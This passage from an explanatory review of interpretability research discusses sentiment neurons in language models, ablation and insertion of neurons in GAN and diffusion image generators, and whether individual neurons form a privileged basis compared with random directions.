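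Radford and colleagues also tested whether the neuron affected what the network wrote. They fixed its value at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews. At +1, one review began "Best hammock ever!" At −1, another complained that the package was blank and "a waste of time and money". Control was imperfect at −1, where every sample contained some negative sentences but one began by calling its product a "great little item". Radford and colleagues suggested that this might be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed five samples for each setting and did not have anyone rate them, so the experiment shows that the neuron influences tone but not by how much.

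Radford and colleagues did not know why sentiment collected in one neuron, but they offered two partial explanations. Sentiment probably helps a great deal in predicting the rest of a review, so training on reviews would favour tracking it closely. And because an LSTM's gates act on each neuron separately, the architecture may encourage features to line up with single neurons, which would make the LSTM's memory a privileged basis.

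### The same result in retrained networks

A neuron found in one network could be an accident of that training run. A version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* submitted to a 2018 conference describes a second network that differed only in how its weights were parameterised. The researchers used separate validation data to pick its best neuron, which classified 92.42% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, slightly more than the original neuron.

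Engineers at the chip company NVIDIA started the *sentiment discovery* project to reproduce and scale up OpenAI's work. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) later used 128 processors to cut the training time for a network of the same size from a month to four hours. An early version of the project's documentation describes a network whose strongest sentiment neuron was number 1285, while OpenAI's was number 2388. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of single sentences from film reviews, NVIDIA's neuron alone scored 86.71%. A classifier that could use every neuron scored 91.27% and gave nonzero weights to 107 of them.

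High values of NVIDIA's neuron indicated negative sentiment instead of positive. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, also retrained the network and found a strong sentiment neuron with the opposite sign from OpenAI's. The sign is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every weight that feeds a neuron's candidate value g also reverses the signs of g, c and h, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Reversing the weights applied to the neuron's output then cancels the change, so the network makes exactly the same predictions. Nothing in training favours either version, and according to NVIDIA's documentation, some runs produced positive sentiment neurons and others negative ones.

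These reproductions used much the same architecture and training data, so they show that the result is repeatable under those conditions, but not whether language neurons match across models more generally.

### How much sentiment information lies elsewhere?

Donnelly and Roegiest doubted that the sentiment neuron was as important as it appeared. Using OpenAI's network, they trained one classifier on all the neurons, one on the sentiment neuron alone, and one on all the other neurons. They did this on four datasets: SST, IMDB, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (MR), and customer product reviews (CR).

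| Neurons available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. On SST, accuracy rose by about two correct answers in a test set of fewer than 2,000 sentences. Donnelly and Roegiest took this as a sign that the neuron can hinder classification, but the difference is too small to support that conclusion.

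The neuron alone also did worse on short texts than on IMDB's long reviews. It made about 11% more errors than the full set of neurons on IMDB, but about 39% more on the shorter texts in SST. Radford and colleagues had measured the neuron's accuracy by itself only on IMDB, where it did best.

Donnelly and Roegiest then deleted each of the other neurons in turn, training a new classifier each time. Their best result on SST, 92.15%, came from deleting a neuron that was barely better than chance when used alone. They concluded that some neurons harm classification. But that result was the best of thousands of attempts, and it beat the full set of neurons by only 0.39 points. Deleting several of the supposedly harmful neurons together brought no substantial gain, as we would expect if most of the improvement was luck.

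In one experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers, each using only 100 randomly drawn neurons. Most did better than the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of the results. They also found other individual neurons that performed comparably to the sentiment neuron.

A group of 100 can do well even if none of its members is much good. Suppose that each neuron carries a weak signal of sentiment plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and that the noise in different neurons is independent. If one neuron is correct with probability p, the average of n such neurons is correct with probability

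Φ( √n · Φ⁻¹(p) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For neurons that are correct 55% of the time, a group of 100 is correct about 90% of the time, which is slightly better than the sentiment neuron's 88.52% on SST. Real neurons in one layer do not have independent noise, so the formula is only a rough guide. It does explain how the sentiment neuron can be far better than a typical neuron and still lose to a random 2.4% of the layer. The comparison is also between one number and a classifier that combines 100 of them.

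Radford and colleagues read the neurons' values after the last character, which could give too much influence to the end of a review. Donnelly and Roegiest also tested for this problem. They added the word "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example, then compared classifiers that used the neurons' final values with classifiers that used each neuron's average over the whole text.

| Test examples | Final values | Average values |
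|---|---|---|
| SST, unchanged | 91.76% | 88.03% |
| SST, one positive word added | 52.17% | 89.13% |
| SST, one negative word added | 72.16% | 89.02% |
| IMDB, unchanged | 92.28% | 92.82% |
| IMDB, ten positive words added | 50.30% | 89.73% |
| IMDB, ten negative words added | 53.17% | 92.68% |

Adding a single word hardly affected the IMDB results, because those reviews are about ten times longer than the others. Adding ten words reduced the final-value classifier's accuracy almost to chance.

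Because this experiment used all 4,096 neurons, it shows that the network's final state mostly reflects the last text it read, not that the sentiment neuron has a particular fault. Radford and colleagues described the neuron as an estimate of "local sentiment" and suspected that the network focused on the last few sentences of a long document. A neuron that tracks local sentiment accurately can still be a poor summary of a review whose tone changes at the end. When Donnelly and Roegiest used averages instead of the final state, they still found a neuron that predicted sentiment, but more of the other neurons had large weights.

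### Sufficient neurons and necessary neurons

A neuron is sufficient for a task if a classifier that uses only that neuron does about as well as one that uses the whole layer. It is necessary if performance falls without it. A neuron can be sufficient without being necessary if another neuron carries an identical copy of the feature. It can also be necessary without being sufficient if the feature is present exactly when one of two neurons is on and the other is off.

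The sentiment neuron behaves much like a neuron that has identical copies. It is nearly enough on its own to classify IMDB reviews, but a classifier can also do without it because the other neurons jointly carry much the same information. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the neuron "contains almost all of the sentiment signal". This is roughly right for IMDB, and less so for SST, in the sense that using other neurons as well would add little. Donnelly and Roegiest showed that it is wrong if it means that the other neurons contain little of the signal.

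However, their deletion test does not settle whether the language model itself depends on the sentiment neuron. They removed the neuron only from the classifier's input, so it was still active while the network processed each review. In an LSTM, every neuron's gates and candidate value depend on the previous outputs of the whole layer. Some of the sentiment information in the other neurons may therefore have come from the sentiment neuron at earlier steps.

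Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a new classifier after each deletion. The new classifier could shift its weight to the remaining neurons, which a network with fixed weights cannot do. So the test shows that sentiment can be recovered from other neurons, but not that the network uses those neurons to make its own predictions.

Lakretz and colleagues avoided both problems in their ablations. They held a neuron at zero while the network was running and judged the damage by the network's own choice of verb, without retraining anything. The equivalent test for sentiment would hold the sentiment neuron at a neutral value while the network read or wrote a review, then measure whether its predictions became worse or its reviews lost their tone. Radford and colleagues instead fixed the neuron at +1 or −1, which shows that the network responds to it but not how well the network would perform without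 it.

Based on their results, Donnelly and Roegiest warned that a classifier that relies on one understandable neuron may be biased. They linked this to work on image classifiers by Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018), who had questioned whether easily interpreted neurons are important to a network. The warning is sound for sentiment classifiers, since using the full set of neurons was more accurate on all four datasets.

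### Sentiment as a direction in transformers

By the early 2020s, transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most language modelling. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to that list. Unlike some recurrent networks, it has no memory cell that it updates from word to word. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment in the residual stream of GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

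They searched for a direction instead of a neuron. The simplest of their five methods takes the average activations for positive adjectives and subtracts the average for negative ones:

d = mean(a | positive) − mean(a | negative).

Their other methods included training a linear classifier, sorting the activations into two clusters, and training a direction to have the greatest effect on the model's answers. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities between pairs ranging from 0.73 to 0.99. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. None had a similarity above 0.03 with a random direction.

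Unlike the sentiment neuron, these directions spread over many coordinates. Tigges and colleagues had expected this, because the residual stream has no activation function of its own and therefore no privileged basis.

The sentiment direction responds to context as well as to single words. Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 examples in which a negation reverses the meaning of a word, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". The negated word's sentiment value changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method used to find the direction.

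To test whether the models use the direction, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of film-review phrases with opposite sentiment. While a Pythia model processed one phrase, they replaced its value along the direction with the value from the other phrase and left everything else unchanged. This reversed the model's judgement in 53.5% of cases with the direction trained to affect the output, 17.4% with the difference between averages, and 0.6% with a random direction. Directions with high cosine similarity can therefore differ threefold in their effect, so similarity alone does not show that two methods have found the same thing.

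They also removed the direction altogether. For a direction d of length 1, this means replacing the activations a with

a′ = a − (a · d) d,

or putting an average value back in place of the one removed. On SST, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. A model that was right 90% of the time, where guessing scores 50%, would fall to about 60% after such a loss. As in Lakretz and colleagues' experiments, the ablation took place inside the running model and nobody trained a new classifier to compensate. It is therefore stronger evidence that a model depends on its representation of sentiment than anything available for the 2017 neuron.

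Removing the direction at commas alone caused nearly half of that loss. Commas express no sentiment, so the model must have been using them to store the sentiment of the words before them. OpenAI had seen something similar in 2017, when the sentiment neuron's value changed more at the ends of phrases and sentences.

Radford and colleagues suggested that an LSTM's gates encourage features to line up with neurons. The contrast between one neuron in their LSTM and a spread-out direction in GPT-2, a transformer, fits this suggestion, but the training data could also explain it. Their LSTM was trained only on product reviews, in which sentiment affects almost every sentence, whereas GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages. Separating the two explanations would require training both architectures on the same text.

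## What did switching neurons on and off in image generators show?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives real photographs and generated pictures, and estimates the probability that each one is real. Leaving out the class labels that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs*, add to the formula, the objective is

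min over G, max over D: E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ],

where x is a real photograph, z is the random list, G(z) is the generated picture, and D is the discriminator's estimate. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this total and the generator to lower it. Nobody has to label any objects in the photographs.

An image generator computes its neurons' values before it produces the picture, so a neuron that is active wherever trees appear can't be detecting them, as a neuron in a classifier could. It either helps to produce the trees or merely accompanies something else that does. A researcher can find out which by changing the neuron's value and looking at the picture. Switching a neuron off, called ablation, shows which objects shrink, vanish or stay the same, and where, whereas ablation in a classifier changes only the predicted class.

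### Matching neurons to generated objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a systematic method. They studied Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens, living rooms or conference rooms. Most of their experiments were on the fourth layer, which has 512 channels. The later layers compute the picture entirely from this layer's output, so that output must contain the information about any tree in the picture. Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether a small group of neurons controls that tree.

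Bau and colleagues first adapted Network Dissection. Generated pictures come without labels, so they used a segmentation network to assign a class to every pixel. It recognised 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They then calculated each channel's overlap (IoU) with each class as before, but chose the threshold that made the marked pixels most informative about the class, rather than marking a fixed share of positions. They counted a neuron as a match if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and it classified more than 75% of pixels correctly.

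One neuron in the dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. It was one of 31 neurons in its layer that matched tables or parts of tables. In the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 neurons in the fourth layer matched sofas. Object neurons were most common in the middle of the network, from the fourth to the seventh layer, whereas in classifiers they are most common near the end. From the tenth layer onwards, the generator's neurons mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

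To check the labels, between five and nine people described the top pictures for each of the 512 neurons in one layer of the living-room generator. For 201 neurons, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automated method gave confident labels to 154 of these, and for 149 of those, most raters accepted the label. The method missed some of the others because the segmentation network had no suitable class. For example, one was active on white stripes above and below the picture.

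A good match between a neuron and an object doesn't show that the neuron produces the object. Bau and colleagues (2020) examined a neuron that matched windows in a generator of kitchen pictures. A threshold on the neuron's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the generator often produced large windows while the neuron was inactive, so other neurons can probably produce windows too.

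### Choosing a set of neurons that causes an object

The second step of *GAN Dissection* tests causes by ablating a group of neurons and, separately, by inserting it. Insertion sets each neuron in the group to a high constant, its average activation in places where the object is present. If U is the group and c is the class of object, the average causal effect is

δ(U → c) = E[ s꜀(picture after insertion) ] − E[ s꜀(picture after ablation) ],

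where s꜀ measures how much of the class the segmentation network finds, and E averages over random pictures and positions. Bau and colleagues divided s꜀ by its usual average so that they could compare common objects with rare ones. Suppose that trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, and that they cover 30% after insertion and 5% after ablation. The effect is then (30 − 5) / 20 = 1.25.

They could have calculated this one neuron at a time, but found that "objects tend to depend on more than one unit". Searching for the best group is much harder, since there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 neurons from 512.

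Bau and colleagues instead gave every neuron a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how far the intervention moves it. With a weight of 0.3, ablation removes 30% of the neuron's activation, and insertion moves it 30% of the way to the high constant. They started with weights proportional to each neuron's overlap with the object, then used gradient descent to increase the causal effect, with a penalty on large weights to favour a small group. They then kept the 20 neurons with the largest weights. They used the same number for every object to make comparisons fair, so 20 is not the minimum number of neurons needed for any object.

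### Which objects disappeared?

In the church generator, ablating larger groups of tree neurons removed more of the trees and left the buildings intact. Bau and colleagues measured the effect in 2020, this time choosing the neurons only by their overlap with trees. Ablating the top 20, about 4% of the layer, reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The pictures looked about as realistic as before.

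After the ablation, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the generator models the scene in more detail than it displays, including parts of a building that a tree hides. But the ablation took place in the fourth layer, so the later layers could have filled the gap by extending the surrounding building, even if no earlier layer had represented the hidden wall.

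Some objects were much harder to remove than others. Bau and colleagues found in 2018 that ablating 20 neurons per object erased most of the people, curtains and windows from 1,000 pictures of conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. The type of scene also mattered. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes similar objects, such as paintings, replaced the windows.

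The researchers argued that an object is hard to remove if the scene almost always contains it. Conference rooms almost always have chairs, for example, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. This is plausible, but they did not test it against a simpler explanation, that the generator spreads some objects over more than 20 neurons. Switching off only 20 would then remove those objects less completely, whether or not they were essential to the scene. The 65 sofa neurons in the living-room generator suggest that such large groups exist.

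### Where could a door appear?

To test insertion, Bau and colleagues set 20 door neurons in the church generator to their high constants at a single position in the fourth layer's grid. On a building, this often produced a door, and it worked best where there was already a window. The doors varied in size, alignment and colour to suit their surroundings. The same intervention produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

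The 2020 study repeated the test at every position in 10,000 pictures. Doors were again easy to add to buildings and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. The effect of these 20 neurons therefore depends on the other activations around them.

In 2018, Bau and colleagues followed their attempts to add doors through the rest of the generator to find where the unsuccessful doors disappeared. The change from each attempt grew from layer to layer and peaked at the twelfth. It affected the final layers more when they tried to add the door near a building than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore suppress a door that does not fit, but the researchers could not explain how.

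They also built a painting program that uses these interventions. The user selects a concept and draws on the picture, and the program activates 20 neurons for that concept at the chosen positions. Erasing sets them to zero. In an example from the 2020 study, adding a dome to a church replaced its steeple, and the generator joined the new dome to the building.

### Removing visual flaws

Ablation could also improve pictures. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, that most activated each of the 512 neurons in one layer. In about ten minutes, they picked out 20 neurons whose pictures had obvious visual flaws. They then set those neurons to zero.

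They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when the two are more alike. They also asked people whether the altered or original picture looked more realistic.

| Neurons ablated | FID | People preferring the altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 linked to flaws | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 chosen at random | 43.17 | 49.9% |

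The random group is a useful control because it shows that removing just any 20 neurons does not have this effect. But the test used 10,000 pictures chosen because they strongly activated the 20 suspect neurons, so these pictures were likely to be flawed. The average improvement over all the generator's pictures would probably be smaller.

Bau and colleagues could also find such neurons without people choosing them. They calculated an FID for each neuron from the pictures that activated it most. Of the 20 neurons with the worst values, ten were among the 20 that people had chosen.

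### What can a group of 20 neurons show about one neuron?

The experiments show that neurons help cause objects to appear in the image, which overlap scores cannot show. A neuron could match trees perfectly because an earlier layer drives both it and the neurons that produce trees. Switching it off would then leave the trees in place. When the researchers switched off their tree neurons, the trees shrank while the buildings remained, which ruled out this explanation for the group as a whole.

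The experiments did not show that each neuron in a group helps to produce the object. In a group of 20, five neurons might produce trees while the other 15 do little. Or all 20 might matter only in combination, with each also contributing to other objects. The tree experiment is therefore compatible with a distributed code for trees. Insertion, in particular, moves the layer's activations towards a pattern of 20 chosen values, so it tests the combination rather than the meaning of any one neuron.

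StyleGAN2, a later generator, provided better evidence for single channels. It has an extra number for each channel, called a style parameter, that adjusts how strongly the channel varies across the picture. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) changed these parameters one at a time. In a face generator, they found separate channels that controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it had, and whether it had an earring.

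To find such channels, they calculated which pixels in each of 1,000 pictures would change most if a style parameter changed slightly, and compared those pixels with labelled regions such as hair or mouth. A channel counted as locally active if it affected the same region most strongly in the majority of pictures, and at least twice as often as any other region. In the face generator, 1,871 of 6,048 channels (about 31%) passed, and more than half of these affected clothes or hair.

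A channel that passes this test affects one region, but it may not control one nameable property. Wu and colleagues inspected the ten most localised channels for each region and judged that four to ten of them controlled something meaningful. Their examples are still closer to one channel with one function than anything in the experiments on groups of 20. They also found that a single property usually depended on only a few channels. This may be partly because StyleGAN2's design gives every channel its own control.

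### From GANs to diffusion models

Most leading image generators are now diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. The same neuron acts at every step, so researchers also have to choose the steps at which they change it. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) described the use of Network Dissection on diffusion models as unexplored.

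Researchers have continued to switch parts of these models on and off, but often not single neurons. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, including David Bau, 2024) compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders in SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model. The researchers generated pictures from pairs of similar prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny, then copied the most relevant neurons or features from one generation process into the other. For the same amount of change to the picture, the autoencoder features brought it closer to the new prompt in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting objects, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere instead. Sparse autoencoders remain in use, for example in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026).

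Researchers still study individual channels. Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, ranked the channels of five diffusion models by the size of their average activation. Setting the largest ones to zero ruined the pictures, while doing the same to an equal number of the smallest ones had little effect. Part of this contrast is unsurprising, because the smallest channels contributed almost nothing to begin with.

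Their other results are more informative. When they grouped the positions in a picture using only the 12 largest channels, the groups roughly separated the main subject from the background. Copying large channels from one picture's generation into another's also transferred recognisable content. But the best results came from copying 1,024 channels at once in four of the models and 512 in the fifth, so the copying experiment is evidence about large groups of channels rather than channels with one concept each.

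Researchers trying to make diffusion models forget something have met a related difficulty. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, found that the neurons most relevant to a concept changed after every step of further training, so an initial list of them was soon out of date. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that different methods identified inconsistent sets of weights as responsible for the same memorised training picture.

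## Is a single neuron more meaningful than a random direction?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that individual neurons are no better to inspect than other directions in a layer, contrary to what anyone who labels neurons assumes.

### Top pictures for random directions

Researchers at the time usually interpreted a neuron by finding the pictures that excited it most. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for picture x, they were looking for

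x′ = arg maxₓ ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 for neuron i and a 0 for every other neuron, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. The result is simply the activation of neuron i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, which gives every neuron in the layer a random weight:

x′ = arg maxₓ ⟨φ(x), v⟩.

Szegedy and colleagues first compared neurons with random directions in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using digits the network had not seen in training. The digits that activated one neuron most strongly were zeros, fives and sixes, which they described as sharing a round stroke in the lower part. The top digits for one random direction were all twos with a loop at the lower left. When they repeated the comparison on AlexNet with ImageNet photographs, each set of top photographs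 seemed to have a common theme, whether it came from a neuron or a random direction.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units". If so, a neuron's label is no more informative than a label for any other direction in its layer.

Their evidence came from looking at the top pictures. For MNIST, they printed the results for four neurons and four random directions. They did not count how many directions of each kind had a clear theme, or ask people to judge the rows without knowing which were which. Themes are also easy to find in MNIST, because the images in any row that happens to show only one digit will share several strokes.

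### Why top pictures are a weak test

A direction can mix unrelated things and still have consistent top pictures. Suppose that neuron A fires only for dogs and neuron B only for cars, that neither activation exceeds 10, and that no picture contains both a dog and a car. A direction that combines them, 0.8A + 0.6B, gives these values:

| Picture | A | B | 0.8A + 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
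| Less clear dog | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Clear car | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Less clear car | 0 | 7 | 4.2 |

A clear car activates this direction three-quarters as strongly as a clear dog does, but every dog with an activation above 7.5 outranks every car. If the dataset has a few dozen such dogs, the top pictures will all be dogs, and anyone who inspects them will call this a dog direction.

The same thing can happen in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of neurons. In a random direction over 256 neurons, a typical weight is about 1/16, while the largest is usually almost three times that. If each picture strongly excites only a few neurons, the top pictures for the direction will mostly be ones that excite the neurons with the largest weights. The direction's theme then comes from those neurons, so its top pictures cannot show that it is as meaningful as the neurons are.

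Zhou and colleagues later found a real example in AlexNet. The pictures that most strongly activated one random combination of channels consistently showed heads, but over the whole dataset the combination matched heads less well than the best single channel did.

*Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article in the online journal Distill, reports that random directions in an image classifier often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. Its pictures of random directions were hand-picked for interpretability, so they do not show how large the difference is.

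### Counting detectors after a rotation

Bau and colleagues counted the concepts that a layer's neurons detected, instead of judging the neurons by eye. They reasoned that if interpretable concepts lie in most directions, replacing the neurons with random directions should change which concepts have a detector but not how many do. If training aligns concepts with neurons, the number should fall.

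To exchange all the neurons at once, they rotated the layer's activations. With two neurons, a rotation of about 37 degrees replaces A and B with

u = 0.8A + 0.6B

w = −0.6A + 0.8B.

No information is lost, because A = 0.8u − 0.6w and B = 0.6u + 0.8w. The same holds for a whole layer. Let f(x) be the layer's activations, g the rest of the network and Q a rotation, with Qᵀ as its reverse. Then

g(Qᵀ Q f(x)) = g(f(x)),

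so a network that reverses the rotation before its next layer makes exactly the same predictions as the original. Any change in the number of detectors must therefore come from the choice of directions, and not from what the layer as a whole represents.

Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, then scored the 256 new directions against labelled pictures in the same way as the original channels. The number of distinct concepts with at least one detector fell by 80%. They also tried partial rotations, and found that the larger the rotation, the fewer concepts had a detector.

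Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on a newer collection of scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and it fell further in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

They also checked that a network could learn to use rotated activations. They kept the convolutional layers fixed and retrained the layers above them, with and without a rotation in between. Accuracy on scenes rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it.

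The rotation test is much better evidence than rows of the pictures that most activate a neuron. Its cut-off for a detector was low and its list of concepts was incomplete, but both applied equally to neurons and rotated directions. The result also explains why Szegedy and colleagues could find random directions that looked meaningful, since about a fifth as many concepts still had a detector after the rotation. However, the test compares neurons only with random directions, so a carefully chosen direction might still match a concept better than any neuron does.

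Zhou and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes in a similar way during training, which would explain why AlexNet had fewer detectors when trained with it. They did not test this explanation.

### Why neurons might be special

Szegedy and colleagues supported their conclusion with the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Directions in the embedding space capture relations between words, but rotating the whole space preserves these relations, so single coordinates are unlikely to mean anything.

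Elhage and colleagues later explained why this comparison can mislead. If you multiply every word embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights applied to the embeddings by M⁻¹, the two changes cancel out, so the model behaves identically even though every coordinate is different. The architecture gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over the other.

In a layer with an activation function, the changes usually do not cancel out. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two neurons have totals of −1 and 1 for one picture and −2 and 2 for another. ReLU turns these into (0, 1) and (0, 2), so the next layer can distinguish the pictures. If we first rotate the totals by 45 degrees, they become (−1.41, 0) and (−2.83, 0). ReLU then turns both into (0, 0), and no later layer can recover the difference.

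The activation function thus makes the neurons' directions different from all others, so the layer has a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but Elhage and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee it. For example, the neuron that fires for both cats and cars does so despite being in a layer with an activation function.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether activation functions cause the alignment. It used activation functions designed to act along a chosen set of directions instead of along the neurons, and trained small autoencoders with them on MNIST and on small colour photographs. Other parts of training can also favour particular directions, so Bird used a plain form of gradient descent and no normalisation.

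To see where the activations gathered, Bird swept a "spotlight" through the layer's space and recorded the share of pictures whose activations lay within about 26 degrees of it:

share(θ) = (number of pictures with d · b(θ) ≥ 0.9) / (number of pictures),

where d is a picture's list of activations scaled to length 1, and b(θ) is the direction of the spotlight at angle θ. After training, the share rose and fell in step with the chosen directions. Activations clustered around those directions and showed no preference for the neurons. Before training, there was no such pattern.

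Bird changed the favoured directions and the activations followed, which is causal evidence, at least for small networks. But this evidence is about where activations cluster, and a cluster need not correspond to one recognisable thing. Bird separately examined groups of pictures with a recognisable meaning, and reports finding some "grandmother neurons" this way.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) approached the question mathematically in *Contravariance Theory*. They considered two networks where a linear formula converts the first's values into the second's at each of two successive layers. In each network, the activation function bends a neuron's response where its total input crosses zero. A linear formula cannot create or remove a bend, so if it works both before and after the activation function, the two networks' bends must coincide and their neurons must match one to one, apart from a change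 of scale.

The argument covers only neurons that the task uses, meaning that their totals cross zero on some inputs and that later layers respond to them. Yamins and Nayebi proved that

share of neurons that match ≥ m / d,

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of the same design needs to use there to solve the task. If the task needs 80 neurons in a layer of 100, at least 80% must match. Two real networks rarely relate to each other by an exact linear formula, so Yamins and Nayebi also derived weaker versions for approximate ones. The theorem gives a reason for neurons to differ from arbitrary directions, but it does not imply that people can name what they respond to.

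### Can a network use any basis?

Zhou and colleagues' network learned to use rotated activations almost as well as the originals. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that their small convolutional network could not do this. It classified CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 92% accuracy. They rotated its first layer at random, froze it, and retrained all the later layers. They then repeated this with each later layer in turn.

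Accuracy fell significantly, and fell further with each deeper layer. Replacing the same layers with random, untrained weights caused a similar drop. Rotating and freezing only one layer also reduced accuracy significantly.

The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations after the activation function, while Brown and colleagues rotated the totals before it. The next layer could reverse the first rotation by adjusting its weights. The second rotation changed what information the function discarded, as in the example with two neurons.

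In a network trained in the usual way, arbitrary directions therefore cannot replace the neurons before the activation function. But more than one basis may still work. Brown and colleagues also compared networks trained from different random starting weights, and found that even very wide networks did not learn the same set of neurons.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether some bases work better than others. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an added objective that rewarded each network for either matching or avoiding the axes of a reference network. The networks rewarded for matching were more accurate regardless of which layer the objective targeted, and the gap was larger for deeper layers.

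The alignment measure depends on the layer's overall representation as well as its single neurons. Rewarding low alignment may therefore have steered a network away from useful information as well as from the reference network's axes. A cleaner test would keep the overall representation fixed and vary only the axes.

In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) argue against neurons as the natural unit. They followed a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet, comparing its neurons with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. High-variance components were almost fully developed after one pass through the training data, while some low-variance components were still changing in the last passes. The neurons did not divide clearly into early and late developers.

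Chen and Bonner conclude that principal components are the natural basis for understanding how a network learns to see. Their result shows that components are more useful than neurons for describing the order of learning. However, they obtained the components by ranking directions in the finished network by variance. Neurons have no such ranking, so the comparison favours components from the start. The result also leaves open whether components match recognisable concepts as often as neurons do, which is what Bau and colleagues measured.

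### Coordinates that should not be special

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the residual stream of a transformer as an example of a space with no privileged basis. The argument about M and M⁻¹ implies that the residual stream's coordinates should be no different from random directions.

They turn out to be slightly special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They measured the kurtosis of its activations,

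kurtosis = mean[(a − μ)⁴] / σ⁴,

where a is the value of a coordinate, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across all the coordinates for one token. Kurtosis is high if a few values are extreme. If features lie in random directions, the values should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher. When the researchers rotated the same activations at random, it fell to almost exactly 3.

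They then searched for the cause. Replacing the model's normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike made no difference, and rounding errors did not seem to be responsible either. They also trained models with random rotations between the layers and the residual stream, and these learned just as well. The remaining candidate was Adam, the training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the coordinates differently from other directions. They did not test this by training a model without Adam.

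High kurtosis shows that some coordinates have extreme values, but those coordinates may not be meaningful. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked for meaningful coordinates in 12 language models, using a rotation test like the one Bau and colleagues had used on AlexNet. They used labels for properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and people's ratings of words for properties such as pleasantness. For each property, they found the coordinate with the highest correlation on one set of examples and scored it on another. They did this before and after rotating the residual stream.

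On average, the original coordinates did better on every type of property, but by only 0.018 to 0.054 in correlation. Nine to 12 of the 12 models showed the advantage, depending on the type. When de Varda and colleagues compared the coordinates of one model with those of another, the average correlation was 0.27 before rotation and 0.25 afterwards. It was higher before rotation in all 12 pairs.

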